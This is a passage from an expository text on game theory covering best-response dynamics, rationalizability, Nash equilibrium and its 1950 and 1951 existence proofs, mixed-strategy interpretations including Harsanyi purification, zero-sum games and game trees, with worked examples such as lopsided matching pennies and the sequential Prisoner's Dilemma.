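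In Cournot's account of the adjustment, each firm responds at every step as if its rival's output will stay the same, even though the rival keeps changing it. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, describes a long debate over why rational firms would ignore information they have. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, notes that firms that know they will meet repeatedly are playing a larger game, in which the best strategy may be quite different. The sequence is still a useful way to find the equilibrium, whether or not real firms would follow it.

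Best responses also depend on which variable the players choose, such as price or quantity. Streb recounts that Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms set prices, not quantities. Suppose all buyers go to the cheaper firm and the rival charges 60. Matching that price earns 900, while charging 59.99 captures the whole market and earns almost 1,800. Charging 59.999 earns slightly more, and there is no highest price below 60, so the firm has no best response. If prices must be in whole cents, 59.99 is the best response, but the rival then wants to undercut it. Bertrand concluded that the price would fall to its competitive level, which here is the unit cost of 30.

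### Best-response cycles

Taking turns doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. Bernheim discusses a game that these payoffs fit, leaving out a fourth strategy for each player that rational players would not use:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

If player I starts with Top, player II's best response is Left. Player I's best response to Left is Bottom, player II's best response to Bottom is Right, and player I's best response to Right is Top. The cycle then repeats forever. Middle and Centre are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium, but the players never reach it unless player I starts with Middle or player II starts with Centre.

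In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) studied how often best-response cycles occur when two players have $n$ strategies each and the payoffs are random. Without ties, every strategy has exactly one best response, so players who take turns playing best responses must eventually enter a cycle. The shortest possible cycle is a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which two strategies are best responses to each other.

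If the two players' payoffs are drawn independently at random, a large game has one pure equilibrium on average, but about 37% of such games have none. The longest best-response cycle typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of strategies each player has. In random zero-sum games, pure equilibria quickly become rare as $n$ grows. Their expected number is $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$, which is ⅔ when each player has two strategies and about 0.0001 when each has ten.

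When the two players have identical payoffs, the only cycles are equilibria. Each switch to a better strategy raises both players' payoffs, so they can never return to a combination they have left. With ten strategies each, such games have just over five pure equilibria on average.

### Never-best responses and strict dominance

Some strategies are not a best response to any belief. One example is Bottom in this game from the previous section, where an even mixture of Top and Middle strictly dominates it:

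| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 1 |

The example illustrates a general result. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is never a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Battigalli calls this the Wald–Pearce lemma, after the statistician Abraham Wald, who discovered a related theorem in the 1940s, and the game theorist David Pearce.

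If a mixed strategy gives a higher payoff than $t$ in every column, it also gives a higher expected payoff under every belief about the columns, so $t$ can't be a best response to any belief.

The other direction is more surprising. If $t$ is never a best response, then for each belief some strategy does better than $t$, but which strategy does better may depend on the belief. By the lemma, a single mixture does better than $t$ for every belief.

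To prove this, imagine a zero-sum game in which player I chooses a mixed strategy $\sigma$ and an adversary chooses player I's belief $\mu$. Player I wins the advantage of $\sigma$ over $t$,

$$D(\sigma, \mu) = u_1(\sigma, \mu) - u_1(t, \mu).$$

Since $t$ is never a best response, player I can make $D$ positive if the adversary has to choose first. Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 implies that the order makes no difference:

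$$\max_\sigma \min_\mu D(\sigma, \mu) = \min_\mu \max_\sigma D(\sigma, \mu).$$

So even if player I chooses first, some mixture makes $D$ positive whatever belief the adversary picks. Those beliefs include certainty about any one column, so the mixture strictly dominates $t$. In the example, both sides of the equation equal ½. An optimal belief for the adversary is that Left and Right are equally likely, and an optimal mixture for player I is to play Top and Middle with probability ½ each.

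If Bottom gives player I a payoff of 2 in both columns instead of 1, it still isn't a best response to Left or to Right. But it is a best response if player I thinks the probability of Left is between ⅓ and ⅔, because neither alternative then has an expected payoff above 2. No mixture can therefore dominate it. Checking a strategy against each pure strategy of the other player is not enough to show that it is never a best response.

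*Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper, 2005) extends the lemma from finite games to games with compact strategy sets, such as all outputs from 0 to some maximum, provided that payoffs vary continuously with what the other players do.

### Beliefs about two opponents

With three or more players, the lemma still holds if a player's belief can be any probability distribution over the combinations of the others' strategies. It can fail if the player must believe that the others choose independently. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, give an example in which player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 has these payoffs:

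| | U, L | U, R | D, L | D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If player 3 thinks that (U, L) and (D, R) each have probability ½, B has an expected payoff of 0.7, while A and C each have 0.5. B is therefore a best response to this belief, so no mixture strictly dominates it.

Now suppose player 3 must treat the other two as independent, with probability $p$ for U and $q$ for L. B's expected payoff is

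$$0.7\,[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,].$$

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't be more than the larger of the two. A's expected payoff is $p$ and C's is $1-p$, so one of them is always better than B. B is now never a best response, even though nothing strictly dominates it. The proof of the lemma fails because the adversary can no longer choose the even mix of (U, L) and (D, R).

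This difference can change which strategies we can eliminate from a game. If player 3 plays A or C, player 1 gets 1 from U and 0 from D, and player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R. If player 3 plays B, players 1 and 2 each get 2 at (U, L) or (D, R) and 0 otherwise. So if we rule out B, players 1 and 2 should choose U and L, and player 3 should choose A. If we keep B, we can't eliminate any strategy.

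Bernheim required beliefs to be independent because players who choose separately can't affect each other's choices. Robert Aumann argued that correlated beliefs are reasonable too. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, side with Aumann on what rationality alone implies. Suppose player 3 doesn't know whether people in a certain situation tend to play safe or to take a risk for a better joint outcome. Learning that player 1 played safe would then make it more likely that player 2 did too, even if the two had never met. One choice can therefore be evidence about another without influencing it, which seems a good reason to allow correlated beliefs.

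### Rationalizability

A rational player never uses a strategy that isn't a best response to some belief. A player who knows that the others are rational should also give zero probability to their never-best responses, which may leave the player with fewer best responses. We can repeat this reasoning for as many rounds as necessary:

1. For every player, delete each strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining strategies.
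2. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The strategies that remain are *rationalizable*. Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* introduced the concept independently in the same 1984 issue of *Econometrica*. Equivalently, a strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a belief about strategies that are themselves best responses to such beliefs, and so on without end. Every strategy in a pure Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, because each player can believe that the others will play their equilibrium strategies. But rationalizable beliefs need not be correct, so a combination of rationalizable strategies need not be an equilibrium.

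In finite two-player games, repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never best responses gives the same result as iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, including those dominated by mixtures, because the Wald–Pearce lemma applies in every round. With more players, the results also coincide if players can believe that their opponents' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce assumed that players believe these choices are independent, which can leave fewer strategies.

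In Cournot's duopoly, the only rationalizable output for each firm is 30. Producing more than 45 is never a best response, because the rival can't produce less than zero. A firm that knows its rival will produce at most 45 should produce at least 22.5. If both produce at least 22.5, neither should produce more than 33.75. Continuing this way gives the same numbers as the sequence of alternating responses, and they converge to 30. Unlike in that sequence, the firms can work out every step before producing anything, so the argument doesn't require them to keep making wrong predictions.

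Bernheim shows that the prediction disappears with a third firm. A firm's best response is now half the difference between 90 and its two rivals' combined output. As before, no firm should produce more than 45. But two rivals who each produce between 0 and 45 can have any combined output from 0 to 90, so every output between 0 and 45 is a best response to some combined output. The elimination stops after one round, even though the only equilibrium is for each firm to produce 22.5.

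In the three-by-three game with a best-response cycle, we can't eliminate any strategies. Player I can justify Top by expecting Right, player II can justify Right by expecting Bottom, player I can justify Bottom by expecting Left, and player II can justify Left by expecting Top, after which the chain repeats. Middle and Centre are best responses to each other, so the players can justify these too. All six strategies are therefore rationalizable, and rationalizability doesn't rule out any of the nine outcomes.

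Bernheim thought the players might prefer to avoid the equilibrium. If they use only the four corners and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, compared with 3 in equilibrium. However, with the payoffs above, a player I who thinks Left and Right are equally likely should play Middle, which gives 5. If player II is certain to avoid Centre, Top is a best response only if player I thinks Right has a probability of at least 5/7, or about 71%. Playing the corners is rational only for players who are fairly confident of guessing right, and they can't both be right, because in every corner one player gets 7 and the other gets nothing.

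## Nash equilibrium: definition, existence and mixed strategies

Players who choose rationalizable strategies can still guess wrong about what the others will do. Nash equilibrium rules this out by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others actually play. In the three-by-three game with the best-response cycle, all six strategies are rationalizable, but the only equilibrium is (Middle, Centre).

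### The definition

Let $\sigma$ be a strategy profile, in which any of the strategies may be mixed. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

$$u_i(\sigma) \ge u_i(\tau_i, \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } \tau_i.$$

The inequality means that $\sigma_i$ gives player $i$ the highest payoff available against $\sigma_{-i}$. If we let $BR_i$ include mixed strategies, we can therefore also define an equilibrium as a profile of mutual best responses, with $\sigma_i \in BR_i(\sigma_{-i})$ for every player $i$.

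In Nash's 1950 terminology, one profile *counters* another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. In the game with the cycle, (Bottom, Left) counters (Top, Left), because Bottom is player I's best response to Left and Left is player II's best response to Top. (Bottom, Right) counters (Bottom, Left). Nash defined an equilibrium as a "self-countering" profile, such as (Middle, Centre). A profile counters itself exactly when each strategy in it is a best response to the rest, so his definition is equivalent to the other two.

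In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) suggest imagining that all players announce their strategies at the same time. If the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, no player wants to reconsider after hearing the announcements.

### Testing a profile

A player has infinitely many mixed strategies to switch to, so we can't check them one by one. In 1951 Nash gave a test that involves only pure strategies. A profile is an equilibrium if and only if every pure strategy that a player plays with positive probability gives that player the highest payoff available against the others' strategies. This follows from the result in the previous section that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when all the pure strategies in it are best responses.

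Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, applies the test to a game with some of the payoffs missing. The headings show the probability with which each player uses each strategy:

| | Left (0) | Centre (⅓) | Right (⅔) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top (¾)** | ?, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle (0)** | ?, ? | 0, ? | 2, ? |
| **Bottom (¼)** | ?, 4 | 5, 1 | 0, 7 |

Player I expects 5/3 from Top, 4/3 from Middle and 5/3 from Bottom. Player I uses only Top and Bottom, which tie for the highest payoff, and so passes the test. Player II expects 5/2 from each column and also passes, so the profile is an equilibrium whatever the missing numbers are. Player II never plays Left, even though it is as good as Centre and Right. This is allowed because every strategy a player uses must be optimal, but a player doesn't have to use every optimal strategy.

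An equilibrium is *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best response to the others' strategies, so any player who deviates alone does worse. Mutual confession in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strict. In Kreps's example, $(s_2, t_1)$ is not strict, because player I would get the same payoff by switching to $s_1$. An equilibrium in which a player randomises is never strict, because that player is indifferent between at least two pure strategies.

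Allowing players to randomise can add new equilibria, as some of the games below show. It doesn't remove any pure equilibria, because a mixture never does better than the best pure strategy in it.

### Equilibrium and dominance

A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so no player uses one in equilibrium. We can therefore cross out strictly dominated strategies, round after round, without losing any equilibria. If only one profile survives, as when the two ice-cream sellers both choose the middle of the beach, it is the game's only equilibrium.

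Weakly dominated strategies can appear in an equilibrium. The last of Nash's six examples in the 1951 paper is a game in which both players get 1 if they choose $a$ and $\alpha$, and both get 0 otherwise:

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **$b$** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The profile $(b, \beta)$ is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But $a$ weakly dominates $b$ and $\alpha$ weakly dominates $\beta$, so either player would switch if there were any chance that the other would. Nash called this equilibrium an example of instability.

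A second-price auction has similar equilibria. Suppose one bidder values the item at $100 and the other at $60. If the second bidder bids $150 and the first bids $0, the second wins for free, and the first would have to pay $150 to outbid them. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium in which the item goes to the bidder who values it less. It depends on both of them using weakly dominated bids. Osborne reports that every finite game has at least one equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies, so we can usually insist on one. But Kreps's example shows that this may rule out an equilibrium that both players prefer.

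### What an equilibrium can lack

Being an equilibrium is a fairly weak property. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be inefficient or unfair. Suppose two people want to go to a concert together, but player I prefers Bach and player II prefers Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to Bach together is an equilibrium, and so is going to Stravinsky together. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability ⅔. Player I then expects 2 × ⅓ = ⅔ from Bach and 1 × ⅔ = ⅔ from Stravinsky, and the calculation for player II is the same with the concerts swapped.

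Each pure equilibrium favours one player. In the mixed equilibrium, both players have the same expected payoff, but it is only ⅔ because they go to different concerts with probability 5/9. Both would prefer either pure equilibrium, in which even the less fortunate player gets 1.

The players also can't choose their equilibrium strategies separately. If player I goes to Bach expecting the Bach equilibrium, and player II goes to Stravinsky expecting the Stravinsky equilibrium, they both get 0. The definition doesn't address how players might settle on one equilibrium, which is part of the question of why anyone would play an equilibrium at all.

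A game's only Nash equilibrium can be inefficient, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both prisoners would be better off if they both refused to confess, but an equilibrium requires only that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Efficient equilibria can also be vulnerable to joint deviations. For example, three business partners, A, B and C, each get 1 if they all stay in the firm. Only A and B can choose to leave. If they leave together, they each get 2 and C gets 0. If only one of them leaves, that partner gets 0 and the other two get 1. Staying is a strict equilibrium for A and B, and it is Pareto efficient because any change hurts someone, but A and B would both gain by leaving together. Some theorists therefore study *strong* equilibria, in which no group of players can change strategies together in a way that benefits all its members. Many games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma,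 have no strong equilibrium.

### The 1950 existence proof

Nash's theorem is that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may use mixed strategies.

The idea is easiest to see when two players have two strategies each. Let $p$ be the probability that player I plays their first strategy and $q$ the probability that player II plays theirs, so that every profile is a point $(p, q)$ in a square. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, player I's best responses trace an unbroken path from the bottom of the square to the top. If player I switches pure strategies at some value of $q$, every mixture is a best response at that value, so the path has no gap. Player II's best responses trace a similar path from the left side to the right. The two paths must meet, and where they do, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

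Nash's 1950 proof extends this idea to any finite number of players and strategies. It uses a 1941 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which the mathematician David Gale suggested to Nash. The theorem concerns rules that assign to each point in a space a set of points in the same space. Under certain conditions, at least one point must belong to the set assigned to it.

Here the points are the profiles of mixed strategies, and the set for each profile contains all the profiles that counter it. The proof checks Kakutani's conditions:

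1. The space of profiles is bounded, includes its boundary and has no holes or dents. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and mixing two profiles gives another profile.
2. Every profile has at least one profile that counters it, because each player has a best response.
3. The set of profiles that counter a given profile is convex, which means that it includes every point on the line between any two of its members. If two strategies are best responses, so is any mixture of them.
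4. If a sequence of profiles $P_1, P_2, \dots$ approaches $P$, and profiles $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ that counter them approach $Q$, then $Q$ counters $P$. Otherwise some player would have a strictly better response to $P$ than the one in $Q$. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so that response would also be better against profiles close enough to $P$, which contradicts the assumption that each $Q_n$ counters $P_n$.

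Kakutani's theorem then implies that some profile counters itself, and such a profile is an equilibrium.

### The 1951 existence proof

Nash thought his second proof was a considerable improvement. It relies directly on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to ordinary functions rather than to rules that assign sets. If a continuous function maps a space like the space of profiles into itself, it must leave at least one point unchanged. In one dimension, for example, the graph of a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself must touch the diagonal somewhere.

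A tiny change in a player's beliefs can make their best response jump from one strategy to another, so best responses don't form a continuous function. Nash instead constructed a function that moves each player gradually towards strategies that do better than their current one.

1. For each pure strategy $a$ of player $i$, calculate how much the player would gain by switching to it, and count a loss as zero:

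$$g_{i,a}(\sigma) = \max\bigl(0,\; u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\bigr).$$

2. Add each gain to the strategy's current probability, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

$$\sigma_i'(a) = \frac{\sigma_i(a) + g_{i,a}(\sigma)}{1 + \sum_b g_{i,b}(\sigma)}.$$

3. Doing this for every player turns the profile $\sigma$ into a new profile $\sigma'$. The payoffs are continuous and the denominator is never less than 1, so this function is continuous. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point, which is a profile with $\sigma' = \sigma$.

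4. If $\sigma$ is an equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching. All the gains are zero, so the function leaves $\sigma$ unchanged.

5. Conversely, suppose that $\sigma$ is a fixed point. Player $i$'s payoff is an average of the payoffs from the pure strategies the player uses, so at least one of those strategies, call it $a$, does no better than the average. Its gain is zero, and its new probability is its old one divided by $1 + \sum_b g_{i,b}(\sigma)$. Since the probability is positive and doesn't change, the divisor must be 1. All of player $i$'s gains are therefore zero. The same is true of every other player, so $\sigma$ is an equilibrium.

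Step 5 matters most because it rules out a profile in which a player has several more profitable strategies but the shifts in probability toward them cancel out. If any strategy would pay more than the player's current mix, the least profitable strategy in use must lose probability.

As an example, start from mutual refusal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 and could get 4 by confessing, so the gain is 1 for confessing and 0 for refusing. The new probabilities are

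$$\text{confess: } \frac{0+1}{1+1} = \frac12, \qquad \text{refuse: } \frac{1+0}{1+1} = \frac12.$$

Each player therefore moves from refusing with certainty to confessing with probability 50%. Mutual refusal is not a fixed point, so it is not an equilibrium. A second application of the function raises the probability of confessing to about 71%, and a third raises it to about 81%. When both players confess with probability $p$, each application divides the probability of refusing by $2 - p^2$. The probability of refusing shrinks towards zero, so the players approach mutual confession.

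In other games, repeating the function may not lead to an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't need it to. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, found three types of behaviour in two-player games with two strategies each. According to Kitchens, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, the dynamics are trivial when there is a dominant strategy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are elliptic in matching pennies, which roughly means that profiles near the equilibrium circle around it. They are hyperbolic in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In that case, profiles move towards a fixed point from some directions and away from it in others. Brouwer's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it, and computing one can be very hard in large games.

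Nash also used this function to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. If the players are interchangeable and all use the same strategy, the function produces another profile in which they all use the same strategy. We can therefore apply Brouwer's theorem to these profiles alone to get a symmetric equilibrium. In chicken, the pure equilibria have one driver swerving and the other driving straight on, so the symmetric equilibrium must be mixed.

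### Why the game must be finite

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins a dollar. If they name the same number, they split the dollar. This game has no pure equilibrium, because a player who isn't winning can always name a larger number.

This game has no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. However one player spreads probability over the whole numbers, there is some number that this player almost never exceeds. The other player can name a larger one and win almost every time. In an equilibrium, each player would therefore have to expect at least 99 cents, which is impossible because they have only one dollar to share. Nash's 1950 proof fails here because some mixed strategies have no best response. If one player gives some probability to arbitrarily large numbers, the other can always improve on any choice by naming a large enough number.

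If we limit the players to numbers up to 100, both naming 100 is an equilibrium. But if they may name any number strictly below 5, including fractions, there is still no largest number and no equilibrium.

Every finite game has an equilibrium but, as Osborne notes, a game can have one without being finite. Cournot's firms can choose from infinitely many outputs, and they have an equilibrium in which each produces 30. More generally, a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

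Some games have equilibria even though their payoffs are not continuous. In an exercise from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2001), two investors compete for a prize of $1. Each spends any amount from 0 to 1, and the one who spends more wins. A tiny increase in spending can turn a loss into a win, so payoffs jump, and there is no pure equilibrium. But suppose each investor chooses an amount between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. Spending $x$ then wins with probability $x$, for an expected profit of $x - x = 0$. Every amount is equally good, so this is an equilibrium. On average, the two investors together spend as much as the prize is worth.

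### Solving matching pennies

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), use a lopsided version with these payoffs in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The players are Row and Column. There is no pure equilibrium. From (Top, Left), Column would switch to Right, Row would then switch to Bottom, Column back to Left, and Row back to Top. If either player chose a pure strategy, the other would have a single best response, and the resulting pair of pure strategies would not be an equilibrium. Both players must therefore mix, so both must be indifferent between their two strategies.

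Let $p$ be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's expected payoffs are

$$\text{Left: } 40p + 80(1-p) = 80 - 40p, \qquad \text{Right: } 80p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 40p.$$

These are equal when $p = ½$. Now let $q$ be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoffs are

$$\text{Top: } 320q + 40(1-q) = 40 + 280q, \qquad \text{Bottom: } 40q + 80(1-q) = 80 - 40q.$$

Row's two actions have equal expected payoffs when $320q = 40$, so $q = 1/8$. In the only equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. Row's expected payoff is 75 cents and Column's is 60 cents.

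It seems odd that Row doesn't favour Top, the only strategy with a chance of winning 320. The reason is that Row's probability $p$ appears only in Column's indifference condition, which contains only Column's payoffs. Row's payoffs determine $q$ instead. Goeree and Holt also studied versions in which Row's payoff at (Top, Left) is 80 or 44 cents, with everything else unchanged:

| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left | Row's expected payoff |
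|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | ½ | 10/11 | 43.6 |
| 80 | ½ | ½ | 60 |
| 320 | ½ | ⅛ | 75 |

If the payoff rose from 80 to 320 and Column kept playing Left half the time, Row would play Top every time, and Column would then respond by always playing Right. In equilibrium, Column must play Left so rarely that Top is no better for Row than Bottom. Row therefore gains only 15 cents on average from a prize 240 cents larger. In experiments, people tend to play Top more often when it pays more, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

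These figures assume that Row values money in proportion to the amount. If Row values a gain from 40 to 320 cents only four times as much as a gain from 40 to 80 cents, rather than seven times, Column plays Left with probability ⅕. Row's even mix doesn't depend on Column's attitude to risk because, as Goeree and Holt point out, Column can receive only two amounts, 40 or 80 cents.

The same approach works in larger games, though the calculations quickly become harder. Nash solved a three-player poker game in which each hand is a single card, high or low. He first used dominance and proofs by contradiction to show that most moves never occur in equilibrium, which left four unknown probabilities. In the only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card only about 31% of the time, and the second player bluffs by opening on a low card about 4% of the time. The third player, who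 has seen what the others do, wins money from them on average.

### Why would anyone mix?

In the equilibrium of the lopsided game, Row expects 75 cents from Top, Bottom or any mixture of the two, so Row has no reason to choose an even mix in particular. Yet if Row played Top 60% of the time, Column would always play Right, and the players would no longer be in equilibrium. The equilibrium seems to depend on players choosing exact probabilities that they have no incentive to choose.

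The equal payoffs make the two strategies consistent with each other. Row doesn't care whether Column is indifferent, and Osborne explains that the theory doesn't assume players mix in order to keep their opponents indifferent.

People do sometimes randomise on purpose, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of tax authorities that audit people at random. The audit rate affects whether people cheat, so the authorities want taxpayers to know it and are not indifferent between rates. In a strategic-form game, Column can't observe Row's probabilities before choosing, so Row can't influence Column in this way.

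Alternatively, the mixture can be interpreted as a belief. Row picks Top or Bottom, and the probability ½ describes Column's uncertainty about which, so neither player has to randomize. But Osborne and Rubinstein object that this makes the prediction very weak. If Row believes Column will play Left with probability ⅛, Top and Bottom are both best responses, so either choice is consistent with the theory.

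Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, proposed a reply that yields more predictions. A payoff matrix never captures everything that matters to a player. Row may slightly prefer Top today for a reason Column can't see. Because of such small private preferences, players are almost never exactly indifferent, so each has a reason to choose a particular pure strategy.

We can work this out for the lopsided game. Suppose Row gets a private bonus $x$ for playing Top, and Column gets a private bonus $y$ for playing Left. Each bonus is equally likely to be anything from $-b$ to $b$ cents, the two are independent, and each player sees only their own. As before, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of Top and Left from the other player's point of view. Row prefers Top when $40 + 280q + x$ is more than $80 - 40q$, which means when $x > 40 - 320q$. Similarly, Column prefers Left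 when $y > 80p - 40$. The probabilities of these events must equal $p$ and $q$:

$$p = \frac{b - 40 + 320q}{2b}, \qquad q = \frac{b + 40 - 80p}{2b}.$$

Solving the two equations for different values of $b$ gives:

| Largest bonus | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 59.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 cent | 50.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 cents | 50.1% | 12.5% |

With bonuses of up to 1 cent, for example, Column plays Left only when the bonus for doing so is at least about 0.75 cents, which happens about one time in eight. Column never randomises but appears to Row to do so. As the bonuses shrink, the probabilities approach those of the original mixed equilibrium.

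Theorists call this *purification* because it replaces a mixed equilibrium with pure ones. Harsanyi proved that it works for every equilibrium of almost every finite game. It can fail in games whose payoffs have certain exact coincidences, which are common in games with several stages.

Purification answers the complaint that players have no reason to follow a mixed strategy, but it requires them to know a lot about each other's hidden preferences. Suppose Row's bonuses range from 0 to 2 cents, but Column believes they range from −1 to 1. Row's average bonus is only a cent higher than Column believes, but Row plays Top every time, while Column expects Top about half the time. Osborne and Rubinstein raise a similar worry about any account that relies on hidden influences. They point out that if a manager's decisions depend on what the manager ate for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs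 could upset the equilibrium. They add that economists who use mixed equilibria rarely say what the hidden influences are.

### Two-player zero-sum games

Mixed strategies have a more direct justification in two-player zero-sum games, where $u_2 = -u_1$. This equality must also hold for expected payoffs. Two players might rank three outcomes in opposite orders but both prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the other two. Osborne and Rubinstein would not count these players' interests as strictly opposed.

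In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, an army has one plane, which can attack one of three targets. Its enemy has one anti-aircraft gun, which can fully protect one target. The attacker wants to maximise the expected damage, and the defender wants to minimise it. If the targets are worth 6, 4 and 3, the equilibrium is:

| Value of target | Probability of attack | Probability of defence |
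|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| 4 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

The attacker attacks the least valuable target most often, because the defender usually protects the most valuable one. If either player uses its equilibrium strategy, the expected damage is 8/3 whichever target the other chooses. The attacker can therefore guarantee average damage of at least 8/3, and the defender can keep it from exceeding that.

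This is an example of the minimax theorem, von Neumann's result of 1928 that also lies behind the Wald–Pearce lemma. The most player I can guarantee is equal to the least to which player II can hold player I:

$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

This common number is the *value* of the game. Nash observed in 1950 that the theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium in these games. Suppose first that an equilibrium exists and gives player I a payoff of $v$. Player II can't gain by deviating, so player I's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least $v$, and the left side is at least $v$. Player I can't gain by deviating either, so player II's equilibrium strategy holds player I to at most $v$, and the right side is at most $v$. The left side can't exceed the right, because player I can't guarantee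 more than player II can prevent, so both sides equal $v$.

Conversely, suppose both sides equal $v$. Player I has a strategy that guarantees at least $v$, and player II has one that holds player I to at most $v$. If they use these strategies, player I gets exactly $v$ and neither player can do better by deviating, so the strategies form an equilibrium. Nash's existence theorem thus includes von Neumann's theorem as a special case.

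All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game therefore have the same payoffs. They are also interchangeable, which means that if player I uses a strategy from one equilibrium and player II uses a strategy from another, the result is also an equilibrium. The two concert-goers could fail to meet because their equilibria were not interchangeable, but players in a zero-sum game never have this problem. A player who chooses an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does.

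Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies don't generally come with this guarantee. In the lopsided game of matching pennies, Row's even mix averages 180 cents if Column plays Left but only 60 if Column plays Right. If Row instead plays Top with probability ⅛, the average is 75 against either column, so Row gets the equilibrium payoff whatever Column does. Column can likewise guarantee the equilibrium payoff of 60 by playing Left half the time. These safe strategies don't form an equilibrium, because Row could get 180 against Column's by always playing Top. A cautious Row might still prefer the safe strategy, since the equilibrium strategy pays more only if Column plays Left more often than in equilibrium.

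## Strategic form and extensive form compared

In a strategic-form game, players choose complete plans before play begins. Many real interactions unfold in steps, and players often see what others have done before they choose. The extensive form describes such a game as a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point.

### Game trees

A game tree starts at a single point and branches from there. As Hillas and Kohlberg describe it, a tree consists of:

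- decision nodes, each with a label that says which player moves there;
- branches, which are the moves available at a node;
- endpoints, which list each player's payoff;
- chance nodes, where a random event such as a deal of cards picks the branch with known probabilities;
- information sets, which group together nodes that a player can't tell apart.

A player must have the same moves at every node in an information set, because otherwise the player could tell from the available moves which node play had reached. If every information set contains just one node, as in chess, the game has *perfect information*.

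Information sets allow a tree to represent simultaneous moves. In a tree for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, player I moves first, and player II has one node after "confess" and another after "refuse". Both of player II's nodes are in the same information set. Player II comes later in the drawing but doesn't know what player I chose, which is all that "simultaneous" means in game theory. The tree could also start with player II. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it chooses, they are playing a simultaneous game.

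### The sequential Prisoner's Dilemma

Now suppose that player II learns what player I has done before choosing. Player II's two nodes become separate information sets, and a pure strategy must specify a response at each. With two possible responses at each of two nodes, player II has four strategies. Player I still has only two:

| | Always confess | Copy player I | Do the opposite | Always refuse |
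|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **Refuse** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Confessing is no longer dominant for player I. If player II plans to copy player I's choice, player I gets 3 by refusing and 2 by confessing. The dominance argument depended on player II's choice being independent of player I's, and now it may not be. But for player II, "always confess" weakly dominates the other three strategies, and in the only pure equilibrium, player I confesses and player II plays "always confess".

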